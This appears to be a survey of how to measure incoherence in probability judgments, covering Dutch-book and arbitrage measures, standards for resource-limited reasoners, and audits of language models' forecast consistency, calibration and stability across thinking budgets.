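An auditor has to measure partial coherence to reward it. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) divides the sure loss by the amount that either the person who stated the probabilities or the bettor invests. Suppose the amount each party invests in a bet is the most they could lose on it. A person who states 0.6 for a claim and 0.5 for its negation pays 1.10 for the two tickets and loses 0.10, or 9.1 percent. The bettor risks 0.40 on one ticket and 0.50 on the other, so the same 0.10 is a gain of 11.1 percent. The arbitrage profit, which counts a stake of 1 for each ticket, is 5 percent.

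The choice of measure can change which reasoners look acceptable. Suppose someone gives each of the ten candidates for a digit of pi a probability of 0.11. Ten tickets, one for each digit, cost this person 1.10, and exactly one pays 1, so they lose 9.1 percent of what they invest. The arbitrage profit is only 1 percent, because the loss of 0.10 is divided by the number of tickets. This person would therefore exceed a limit of 2 percent on the first measure but not on the second. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, work out how a bettor can do best under each of their two measures when the claims are exclusive alternatives like these.

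*How to apply Rates of Incoherence to Uncertainty about Logic and Mathematics* (2019) applies measures of incoherence to questions that thought alone could settle. If only the world that agrees with arithmetic counts as possible, someone who gives "this digit is a 7" a probability of 0.1 is incoherent to a degree that equals their error. Measured by arbitrage profit, that degree is 0.9 if the digit is a 7 and 0.1 if it isn't. Reducing this kind of incoherence is worthwhile, but the reasoner can only be sure of doing it by calculating the digit. Partial coherence is a separate goal from being right only if some worlds that contradict arithmetic also count as possible.

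A small inconsistency can also become a large one when evidence arrives. Suppose someone gives A 0.05, "A and B" 0.03 and "A and not-B" 0.03. The last two should add up to 0.05, but they add up to 0.06. If the person then learns that A is true and divides each by 0.05, as the usual formula requires, B and not-B both get 0.6. The arbitrage profit rises from about 0.003 to 0.1. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that the standard rule for learning from evidence is not defined for someone who starts out incoherent. They propose a property that a plan for updating should have whether or not the person starts out coherent.

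### Accuracy, bets and decisions

In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), Julia Staffel argues that thinkers gain more of the benefits of full coherence as they get closer to it. Any incoherent set of probabilities can be moved towards coherence in a way that steadily increases its accuracy in every possible world and reduces its vulnerability to Dutch books. Staffel offers this as a way to evaluate imperfect thinkers and leaves open how a particular person should revise their beliefs.

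Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, accepts the general strategy but objects that resistance to Dutch books is a poor measure of practical value. Suppose Joshua knows that a coin lands heads 20 percent of the time, yet assigns probability 0.2 to heads and 0.2 to tails. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, and adopting them lowers his total squared error from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin lands. Joshua then chooses between two options. The first pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and the second loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. With 0.2 for heads, he picks the second, which is worth 4.6 on average. With 0.5 for heads, he picks the first, which is worth only 3.8, so the correction that removes the Dutch book also makes his choice worse.

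Joshua should instead keep 0.2 for heads and raise tails to 0.8. The total error will rise to 1.28 if the coin lands heads, but the average error, given the chances Joshua knows, is 0.32, compared with 0.5 for the nearest coherent numbers (0.5 and 0.5). Even 0.2 and 0.794, which a bettor could still exploit, would guide Joshua at least as well as 0.5 and 0.5 in every choice between two options that depends on the coin. So moving to the nearest coherent numbers makes sense for someone who knows only that their numbers conflict, but someone with evidence about which number is wrong should use that evidence.

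Konek would measure practical value by how far a person's choices fall short of the best available ones, averaged over the decisions they might face. Like the measure of accuracy, this is a strictly proper scoring rule. If the two measures are similar enough, there is always a small step towards coherence that improves both accuracy and practical value in every world, though Konek proves this only for a claim and its negation. If the measures are less similar, there may be no such step. Konek's example is a person who gives a claim 0.9 and its negation 0.2, with accuracy and practical value measured by two common scoring rules.

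### Correcting one inconsistency at a time

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described the problem of second best, in which one condition for the best outcome cannot be met and meeting more of the others may make things worse. The same can happen with probabilities. Suppose Ann, Bea and Cal are the only candidates in an election. A forecaster gives each a 0.3 chance of winning and gives "Ann or Bea wins" 0.7. Noticing that 0.3 + 0.3 is not 0.7, the forecaster lowers the 0.7 to 0.6. This removes that conflict, but "Ann or Bea" and "Cal" used to add up to 1 and now add up to 0.9. The arbitrage profit rises from 0.033 to 0.05. If the candidates are equally likely to win, the change also makes the forecast less accurate, because 0.7 was 0.033 too high and 0.6 is 0.067 too low.

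One remedy is to correct all the probabilities together. The nearest coherent probabilities are 0.34 for Ann, 0.34 for Bea, 0.32 for Cal and 0.68 for "Ann or Bea". But finding the nearest coherent list is NP-hard in general, and even a reasoner with few claims may not notice every rule that connects them.

A remedy that takes less computation is to apply the projection only to the rule the forecaster has noticed. It spreads the correction across all three numbers, raising Ann and Bea by 0.033 each and lowering "Ann or Bea" by 0.033. The total squared error then falls by 0.0033 whoever wins. The proof still works because every possible outcome obeys the rule, so the lists that satisfy it form a larger shape that contains all of these outcomes. Benavoli and colleagues' P-coherence would also work for the same reason. The second-best problem therefore arises for a reasoner that changes whichever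 number is easiest to change, and a reasoner can avoid it without knowing all the rules. A developer could also train a model to reconcile its forecasts this way.

However, the projection starts from finished numbers and doesn't account for the computing time needed to produce them. *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that the ways of thinking that give a person with limited resources the most accurate answers are often not the most coherent. One of its examples is a buyer who chooses the cheaper of two cars unless the prices differ by less than $1,000, in which case the buyer chooses the safer one. Car A costs $19,000 and has four stars for safety, car B costs $18,600 and has two and a half, and car C costs $17,800 and has one. The buyer prefers A to B and B to C because they are safer, but prefers C to A because it is $1,200 cheaper. Always choosing the cheapest car would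 be consistent, but the buyer would then choose C over the safer B to save $800.

A similar tradeoff arises with judgments. One shopper carefully works out which cereal an aunt would like, reuses that answer on later trips, and reconsiders it from time to time. Another applies the same crude rule on every trip. The first shopper will sometimes contradict last week's answer, but will eventually notice that the favourite now comes in a small, expensive box. These examples make the tradeoff plausible but don't show how large or common it is, and the paper claims only that it occurs often. The tradeoff still matters to anyone who judges a reasoner by coherence alone, because following a crude rule can be the easiest way to be coherent.

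### Standards for a reasoner with ten seconds

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have proposed several standards that do not require full coherence. To compare them, suppose a reasoner has ten seconds to give probabilities for "8,633 is prime" and "8,633 is not prime". The number is 89 × 97, so full coherence over arithmetic requires 0 and 1. Someone who checks only that it is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 could sensibly answer 0.4 and 0.6, since about four in ten numbers of this size that pass that check are prime.

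Ian Hacking's "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967) replaces logical possibility with personal possibility. As Skipper and Bjerring explain, a claim is personally possible for someone who does not know it to be false, and their probabilities need to respect only the connections they know about. The ten-second reasoner is allowed to answer 0.4 and 0.6 because it has not found the factors. Hacking does not require people to draw even the simplest inferences, because such requirements soon lead back to logical omniscience. He suggests instead that people are at fault if a bettor who knows no more than they do could make a Dutch book against them. In 1985 Ellery Eells objected that if a person has not noticed an incoherence, such a bettor has not noticed it either. A reasoner that answers 0.6 and 0.5 would therefore pass as long as it was unaware of the conflict. An auditor can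 avoid this by choosing the critics in advance, as in multicalibration, so that their ability to find errors does not depend on how careful the reasoner is.

In his theory of minimal rationality, from the 1980s, Christopher Cherniak argued that a person must draw some of the useful conclusions that follow from their beliefs, and sometimes remove contradictions, to count as having beliefs at all. He also argued that people need a small short-term memory that they can search and check quickly, because they don't have time to go through everything they know. On this view, the reasoner should use its ten seconds to check whatever it has in mind. But "some" and "sometimes" are vague. If a reasoner that answers 0.6 and 0.5 today has caught plenty of other conflicts, we can't fault this answer under Cherniak's theory.

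Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, represent a state of mind by several probability functions, each for a different situation, because people can use what they know in some situations and not in others. For example, someone who can spell "dreamt" may still fail to think of an English word that ends in "mt". Elga and Rayo require a person's probabilities to respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" for the claims the person is attending to. Someone thinking about whether 8,633 is prime must therefore give "prime" and "not prime" probabilities that add up to 1. They need not see what follows from a long chain of such steps, because they do not have the whole chain in mind at once.

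In this theory, thinking is also an action a person can choose. Elga and Rayo imagine that Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson has seconds to solve a logic problem before a bomb explodes, and that a note within reach contains the answer. Standard decision theory treats Watson as already certain of the answer, so looking at the note would be wasted effort. In Elga and Rayo's version, Watson can compare the expected benefit of looking, answering or thinking about some part of the problem. Each thought gives him access to a few more logical connections, which he keeps for later.

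Requiring coherence only among the claims a reasoner is considering together can still be too strict. Elga and Rayo credit Sinan Dogramaci with the example of a card player who assigns probability 4/52 to "ace", 13/52 to "heart" and 1/52 to "ace of hearts". With "ace" and "heart" in mind, the player would have to assign exactly 16/52 to "ace or heart" immediately, which is hard to do in the middle of a game. The requirement is also too weak, because a reasoner can satisfy it by never thinking about two related claims together. An auditor who applies it to a language model should therefore put related questions in the same session.

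Skipper and Bjerring's standard applies to what a person could come to believe by reasoning, not to what they believe at a given moment. If B follows from A within n steps and someone gives A a probability of 0.7, the standard requires that some reasoning of at most n steps would lead them to give B at least 0.7. An auditor could test this by allowing the person time for n steps and then asking again for the probability of B. Franz Berto and Mark Jago object that this describes what people can infer, not what they should. Skipper and Bjerring reply that the standard at least rules out demands beyond a person's abilities, and that nobody should draw every conclusion within reach, since most would be useless.

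A further difficulty for a reasoner with a deadline is that n measures the length of a piece of reasoning but not the time needed to find it. Showing that 8,633 is not prime takes one multiplication once the factors are known, but finding them by trying the primes in order takes 24 divisions. A conclusion could therefore lie within n steps even though the reasoner has no realistic chance of reaching it in ten seconds.

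Resource rationality, which Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and other cognitive scientists have developed, takes that search time into account. Under this approach, the best procedure is the one that makes the best use of limited time and computing power, and coherence matters only as far as it helps. Suppose the reasoner first assigns 0.6 to "prime" and 0.5 to "not prime". Making the two add up to 1 lowers the squared error by 0.0025 per claim. In the earlier example with the numbers up to 1,000, checking for divisibility by 3 lowered it by 0.027 on average, about ten times as much. The reasoner should therefore try some divisions first and make its numbers add up if it has time left.

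One objection is that working out the best use of ten seconds takes up part of them, as does deciding how long to spend working it out. Elga and Rayo acknowledge the same regress in their own theory. A designer can avoid it by choosing the procedure beforehand, but then has to know what questions the reasoner will face and how much accuracy matters on each. An auditor would need the same information. A reasoner that answers 0.6 and 0.5 may have used its ten seconds well, but the auditor can only find out by comparing its procedure with others over many questions.

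## Audits of language models' probabilities

An auditor can test a language model's coherence by asking it related questions and comparing the answers, without knowing which answers are right. The main burden is the number of calls, where a call is one request to the model, usually in a fresh session.

### Early checks

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed such comparisons for models whose decisions people cannot grade. They first tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating the board does not change who is winning. But in 0.6 percent of 200,000 such positions, the program's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Letting the program search eight times as many positions before each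 evaluation cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Fluri and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for forecasts. The sum of GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its negation differed from 1 by more than 0.2 in 10.9 percent of cases, compared with 52.6 percent for GPT-3.5. The improvement was smaller on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. GPT-4 failed in 58.8 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 68.6 percent. When the researchers told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both, its negation failures dropped to 2.9 percent, but it became slightly less consistent across paraphrases.

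In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) scored violations of ten consistency checks by the profit that a trader could guarantee. They counted a failure when the answers were at least as inconsistent as probabilities of 0.5 for a claim and 0.6 for its negation. o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed the negation check on 58 percent of questions taken from forecasting sites. Some checks tracked accuracy much better than others. Across models, violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

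Paleka and colleagues then tried to make a forecaster more consistent by asking it related questions, adjusting all its answers until they agreed, and returning the adjusted answer to the original question. The related questions have related questions of their own, so the adjusted answers can still conflict, and the procedure can run again on its own output. With all ten checks, r rounds take 49^r calls per question. For the small model GPT-4o-mini, the researchers estimated that one round would cost about $0.02 per question and four rounds, or 5.8 million calls, about $2,500.

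They therefore tested only a few checks. Four rounds of correction for negation cut GPT-4o-mini's failure rate on negation from 43 to 9 percent. But its failure rate on the rule for "A and B" rose from 20 to 65 percent, and its Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. These results are consistent with the proof that correction lowers error, because the proof covers the total error over all the related questions, while these scores count only the original ones.

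One correction did reduce other kinds of inconsistency. It compared the probability of A with the average of its probabilities given B and given not-B, weighted by the probabilities of B and not-B. Four such corrections, with 13 forecasts per question, reduced the average violation on all ten checks and improved the Brier score to 0.173. Paleka and colleagues still concluded that correcting one kind of inconsistency does not reliably reduce the others or improve accuracy.

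### Fifteen models and fourteen questions

A model can pass several separate checks and still be incoherent. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposed scoring all of a model's answers together by arbitrage profit, the guaranteed profit someone could make by betting against them. If there is none, de Finetti's theorem implies that the answers agree with some probability distribution, so no further test of the same answers could show them to be incoherent.

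Andrews and Sarkar applied this proposal to stock returns. They gave each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and asked about the next day's return. Cutoffs at −1, 0 and 1 divide the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. They asked about each event in a separate call, for 100 stock-days (a stock on a particular date) in late 2025 and 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. With all the variants, they collected 365,100 answers.

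To find the arbitrage profit, let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i and bᵢ the bettor's stake on it, which is negative if the bettor sells. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The bettor chooses the stakes that make g as large as possible, subject to

Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ g for every outcome j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The first condition guarantees that the bettor gains at least g whatever happens, and the second limits the total stake to 1. With 14 events and 4 outcomes, a computer can solve this linear program almost instantly.

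In one unusually incoherent case, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two numbers should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of one on the wide range. Whatever the return is, the payouts cancel, and the bettor keeps a third of the 0.0334 difference, about 0.011.

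OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download, had the lowest average profit, 0.002, equivalent to giving 0.502 to both a claim and its negation. For this model, the profit was at least 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days. The models gave four decimal places, so rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, 0.199, equivalent to giving about 0.7 to both.

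The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of this agreement is mathematically necessary. On average, Mistral's answers differed from the nearest coherent ones by at least 0.199 on some event, so switching to coherent answers would have lowered its Brier score by at least 0.0028 (0.199² divided by 14) whatever the stocks did. That is about a seventh of the gap between the best and worst Brier scores. The rest of the agreement may only reflect that better models are better at both. Some models may also have seen the actual returns in training, which would affect their accuracy scores.

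Coherence was easier to measure than accuracy from the same number of stock-days. Andrews and Sarkar could tell apart 101 of the 105 pairs of models by arbitrage profit, but only 32 by Brier score.

### Linked questions and longer horizons

Andrews and Sarkar ran their further experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B. In one, they showed the model two stocks and added 16 questions about both at once, such as whether stock A would be in the lowest range and stock B in the highest. The average profit rose by 0.0024, more than the model's entire original score.

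Adding questions can only raise the score, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. Each set had eight questions, four of them about the ranges for one stock. In the linked sets, the other four split one of those ranges according to what the second stock did, so their probabilities had to add up to the probability of that range. In the dispersed sets, the joint questions concerned different ranges, so no such sum applied. Profits were 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and 0.002 higher in a similar comparison between two days of the same stock. The model therefore did worse when its answers had to satisfy one more equation.

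Forecasting over h days gives 4^h possible outcomes, and the linear program needs a condition for each. Andrews and Sarkar stopped at four days, which gives 256 outcomes and is still easy to solve. Twenty trading days would give about 1.1 trillion. The number of events grows even faster. One day has 14, so an auditor can ask about all of them, but two days have 65,534. Beyond one day, an auditor has to select which events to ask about, and a model that passes may still give conflicting probabilities for the events left out.

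An auditor can avoid the exponential growth by testing only small groups of claims. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) defines a series of bounded critics, each allowed to bet on at most k logically linked claims at a time. For any fixed k, checking against such a critic takes polynomial time. With 100 claims there are at most 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples to check, but the auditor needs to query the model only 100 times, because each answer can be reused in every group that contains the claim.

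### Stray remarks, averaging and asking everything at once

Andrews and Sarkar also added short notes from the user that should have made little or no difference to the forecast. Most of them made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, including a remark that the user had had coffee that morning. Incoherence increased most, up to about ten times the original score, when the note said that the user was optimistic about the stock or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 percent, possibly because such notes pull every answer in the same direction. If each answer moved a tenth of the way towards 0.7, the probabilities of a claim and its negation would add up to 1.04, and this alone would give a profit of 0.02.

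Dragonevskiy proves that a model can become sensitive to irrelevant wording by learning its training text perfectly. Suppose half the writers of that text assert a claim and half deny it, and that 60 percent of those who assert it write informally, compared with 40 percent of those who deny it. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.6 after an informal question and 0.4 after a formal one. A bettor can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true for 0.4 and sell it back for 0.6, gaining 0.2 whether or not the claim is true. More text of the same kind would not help, because a writer's style in that text is evidence about what the writer will assert, even though a user's style is not evidence about whether the claim is true.

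Relevant information could also make GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Its incoherence score rose when Andrews and Sarkar named the company, and rose further when they added a news headline. Telling the model to count how many past returns fell in each range and start from those proportions made it much less coherent, but giving it the finished counts made it more coherent.

Averaging the answers to repeated calls can never raise the arbitrage profit above the average of the separate profits, but averaging five passes brought only a modest improvement. The model gave the same answer all five times to 95 percent of the questions, so there was little random variation to remove.

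Putting all 14 questions in a single call removed almost all the incoherence, leaving about as much as rounding would produce. Pairing each event with its negation also helped, while pairing events with little logical connection made the model less coherent. The single call with every question did better than averaging five separate passes, which takes 70 calls. With all the questions in one prompt, the model can estimate the four ranges once and add them up, much like a reasoner that answers every question from the same sample of worlds. Andrews and Sarkar do not expect ordinary users to ask questions this way, and a user who asks one question today and another next week cannot put both in the same call.

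### Inferring a hidden cause

The check that carried over in the experiments by Paleka and colleagues is a case of the law of total probability,

P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z),

where the sum runs over a list of possibilities z, exactly one of which is true. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tests whether models obey this law when nobody tells them which possibility is true and they have to infer it from records.

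In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The item gives the model each source's track record and states that careful sources are right 85 percent of the time and careless ones 55 percent. Given the records, one newspaper has a 0.258 probability of being careful. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 0.307. Potash asks for each of these probabilities in a separate call, which takes 1 + 2K calls for K possibilities, or five here.

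The score is the residual, the gap between the model's direct answer for X and the answer its other probabilities imply. Potash measures it in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so a change from 1 to 2 percent counts about as much as one from 33 to 50 percent. Near 50 percent, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

A residual can come from unstable answers or from a lasting conflict between them. To separate the two, Potash asks some questions in three wordings. If an item's residual scatters around zero as the wording changes, the model is only noisy, but if it stays on one side of zero, the model's judgments conflict. To calculate the persistent error, Potash averages the three residuals for each item, takes the mean of the squared averages, subtracts a third of the noise variance, which is what noise alone would contribute, and takes the square root.

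| Model | Effort setting | Average residual | Persistent error | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | medium | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | medium | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | high | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | low | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4,400 |
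| GLM 5.3 | high | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 1,100 |

GLM and Gemini have the same average residual, but GLM's is mostly noise, which averaging several calls should reduce. Averaging would not remove Gemini's persistent error, which is more than twice as large as GLM's. The persistent error was clearly above zero for four models: GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku. These estimates are rough because they rest on 83 tests from 57 items. For Gemini, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.10 to 0.40. The persistent errors point in different directions on different items, so an overseer cannot remove them with a fixed correction.

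When the made-up records stated every number and the model only had to calculate, no model's average residual exceeded 0.055. The models had the most trouble when the prompt used words such as "usually" instead of numbers and the claim was true only if several linked statements were all true. On these items, the average residual was 0.80 for Haiku, 0.64 for Gemini, and 0.16 even for GPT-6.1 Sol.

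Potash's items have known answers, so the study can also compare coherence with accuracy. Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The direct answer was two to five times as far from the truth when the residual was above 0.5 as when it was at most 0.1. Part of this association is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. A large residual is therefore a useful warning even when the right answer is unknown, but it does not show which answer is less accurate. When the two answers conflicted, the less accurate one was usually the direct answer for Gemini and the answer built from parts for Haiku and DeepSeek.

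Models that reasoned for longer were not more coherent. The two models with the smallest residuals wrote the fewest reasoning tokens, while DeepSeek, which had the third smallest, wrote over 30 times as many as either. This comparison is weak evidence about thinking time because the models come from different developers and ran at different effort settings. Potash ran four at medium, GLM and DeepSeek at high because they offer no medium setting, and Grok at low to save money.

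Potash therefore also compared different wordings of the same question to the same model. The length of the reasoning was barely correlated with coherence (between −0.08 and 0.13), though the uncertainty allows for a modest effect in either direction. Potash did not vary the model's reasoning budget, so the lengths differed only because the model happened to write more for some wordings than others. Extra reasoning may also help with other kinds of consistency. Andrews cites work by Tak and colleagues in which models that used more reasoning tokens came closer to satisfying the standard axioms of rational preference.

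### Reconciling forecasts through their reasoning

When two forecasts conflict, the reasoning behind them may show which one is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance that a candidate wins by at least 1 percent at 0.40, and by at least 5 percent at 0.50. The nearest consistent forecasts are both 0.45. But if the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, this change makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

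The forecaster was GPT-5.1, a model from November 2025, with access to web search. For each question, another model wrote related ones: the negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of events in which each implies the next. The resulting groups averaged about seven questions. GPT-5.1 answered each question separately and explained its answer. A smaller model, which the researchers had trained for this, then read all the questions, forecasts and explanations in the group and revised the probabilities.

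GPT-5.1's original forecasts were far from coherent. Its probabilities for a claim and its negation should sum to 1, but the sums were off by about 0.22 (root-mean-square error), and those for a full set of alternatives were off by about 0.47. Its Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions but 0.176 on their negations. A coherent forecaster would score the same on both, since an error of 0.3 on a claim is also an error of 0.3 on its negation. This gap may explain why correcting for negation made GPT-4o-mini less accurate, since the correction mixes the model's original answer with its answer to a question it handles less well.

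On 1,587 test questions, the method improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent and reduced the three measures of inconsistency by 82 to 90 percent. The table compares the method with some alternatives.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sum rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model reads related questions and reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| The same without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
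| The same without training for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model reads ten answers to one question | −8.9% | −58% |
| Average of ten answers to one question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the reasoning allows a forecaster to become more consistent and more accurate at once. Their comparisons support this but also suggest that consistency contributed little to the gain in accuracy. A model that read ten answers to the same question, with no related questions, improved the Brier score almost as much as the full method did. The version without consistency training improved it slightly more than the full method, though the difference could easily be chance. The related questions and the consistency training made the forecasts agree with no significant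 loss of accuracy. GPT-5.1 could also satisfy every rule when told to, but its forecasts got worse.

Training a model only for consistency can also make it overconfident or make its answers uninformative. Dragonevskiy trained small models against a critic that looked for Dutch books, and the profit available from betting on a statement and its negation fell about a hundredfold. But half the runs ended with uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy added a term that rewarded calibration. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, had near-zero incoherence but was almost completely confident on most questions. An audit therefore also needs some questions with known answers.

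### Which checks models pass, and the cost in calls

| Check | Calls | Results |
|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation | 2 | Typical error at most 0.02 in Potash's seven models; about 0.22 for GPT-5.1 with web search |
| K alternatives that must sum to 1 | K | Typical error at most 0.02 in Potash's models; about 0.47 for GPT-5.1 with web search |
| 14 events about one stock, asked separately | 14 | Average profits from 0.002 to 0.199 across 15 models |
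| The same 14 events, asked together | 1 | GPT-OSS-120B passes, apart from rounding |
| Total probability with K hidden possibilities | 1 + 2K | Average error below 2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and about 6 for Claude Haiku 5.5 |

Current models therefore pass simple sum checks when the prompt contains all the evidence. Their errors are much larger with web search, possibly because a model that looks up a claim and its negation in separate sessions can find different articles. GPT-5.1 is also older than the models Potash tested. When the model has to infer a hidden cause, only the best models come close to passing. In the stock audit, every model for which Andrews and Sarkar state a score left some profit to be made when they asked the questions separately.

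The table gives the number of calls for one pass. Asking each question in three wordings, to tell noise from persistent error, triples that number. The price per call varies widely by model. Potash's 1,590 calls cost $4 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $70 for Grok 4.7, so a five-call test of total probability costs about 1 cent with GPT-6.1 Sol and 22 cents with Grok 4.7.

A developer could instead require the model to run the check itself before answering, but the calls would then count toward its limit on reasoning tokens. At the average lengths in Potash's study, five answers take GPT-6.1 Sol about 2,000 reasoning tokens, well within a cap of 8,192. DeepSeek V4-Pro uses about 84,000 for five answers, and even one of average length would exceed the cap.

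## Experiments on thinking time, stability and calibration

Researchers have to give the same model the same questions at several thinking budgets to learn what extra thinking time does. Potash found almost no link between the length of a model's reasoning and its coherence, but the length in that study varied only by chance. Other researchers have deliberately varied the budget and measured calibration and stability. A model is stable if it gives the same answer when someone repeats the question.

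### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or in a different way each time. They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is A, and a model gives A a probability of 0.9 in half its runs and 0.3 in the other half. The average is 0.6, which is 0.4 short of 1, so the squared bias is 0.16. Each run is 0.3 away from the average, so the variance is 0.09. These add up to the average squared error of the runs, 0.25. The variance share is the fraction of the error that comes from variance, here 0.09/0.25, or 36 percent. For a whole set of questions, the researchers divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors, so the questions with the largest errors count most.

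Hägele and colleagues call this fraction "error-incoherence", but it doesn't measure vulnerability to Dutch books. A model that assigns probability 0.6 to A and 0.5 to not-A in every run has no variance, yet a bettor can exploit it every time. Another model might give probabilities that are coherent within each run but vary between runs.

In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family. The tasks included hard science questions (the GPQA benchmark), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. Each model answered each question at least 30 times. For the science and general knowledge questions, the researchers used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt and took three answers with each, so the variance reflects changes in the prompt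 as well as randomness in the model's sampling. They also asked Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models for a probability for every option, so an answer could show uncertainty instead of committing to one option.

### Long runs and large budgets

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by the length of the reasoning they drew, and the variance share rose with length across all the tasks. Models also got the questions with long reasoning wrong more often, so this comparison can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

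To compare runs on the same question, the researchers split each question's runs at the median length. On the science questions and the software repairs, the longer half had a much larger variance share, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

This is possible because two sets of runs with the same accuracy can differ in which wrong answers they give. Suppose a model picks the correct option, A, from four options in 60 percent of its runs. If we treat each answer as probability 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and add up the squared errors over the four options, the total error averages 0.80 whichever wrong options the model picks. If it always picks B when it is wrong, the squared bias is 0.32 and the variance is 0.48, or 60 percent of the total. If it spreads its wrong answers evenly over B, C and D, the squared bias is 0.21 and the variance is 0.59, or 73 percent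 of the total.

The researchers then raised the budget, using the OpenAI models' low, medium and high settings and caps from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens for Sonnet 4. On the science questions, a larger budget improved accuracy and slightly lowered the variance share for every model except Sonnet 4. The change was much smaller than the difference between short and long runs at a single setting.

These results can all be true, because longer runs can vary more without the extra length causing the variance. A run may be long because the model tried one approach, abandoned it and started again. Suppose that at a low setting, runs without a restart take 2,000 tokens and have a variance of 0.02, while runs with one take 6,000 tokens and have a variance of 0.10. At a high setting, they take 4,000 and 9,000 tokens, with variances of 0.01 and 0.08. Longer runs vary more at both settings, yet the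 higher setting makes both kinds of run more stable. An overseer could therefore treat an unusually long run as a warning sign without concluding that the model should have a smaller budget.

It is less clear why a larger budget helps. Hägele and colleagues suspect that it gives models more opportunity to backtrack and correct mistakes, but developers do not publish how their budget settings work. As a rough test, the researchers counted how often the word "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's reasoning. The word's frequency had no clear relation to the variance share on the science questions, and on general knowledge questions the share was larger when the word appeared more often.

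Using a larger model did not reliably make errors more consistent either. Within the Qwen3 family, variance made up a smaller share of larger models' error on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose because bias fell faster than variance as the models grew.

### Averaging several runs

Ensembling, or combining the answers from several runs, reduces variance more dependably. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. With E runs in a group, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E and the bias stayed the same.

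In the example with a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.09, averaging three runs cuts the variance to 0.03 and the total error from 0.25 to 0.19. Averaging nine runs cuts the variance to 0.01 and the error to 0.17. The variance share of the error falls from 36 percent to 16 percent with three runs and 6 percent with nine. The first two extra runs remove 0.06 of error, and the next six remove only 0.02. More runs cannot bring the error below 0.16, because the average answer is still 0.6. If the runs share one token budget, each of nine runs gets only a ninth of the tokens.

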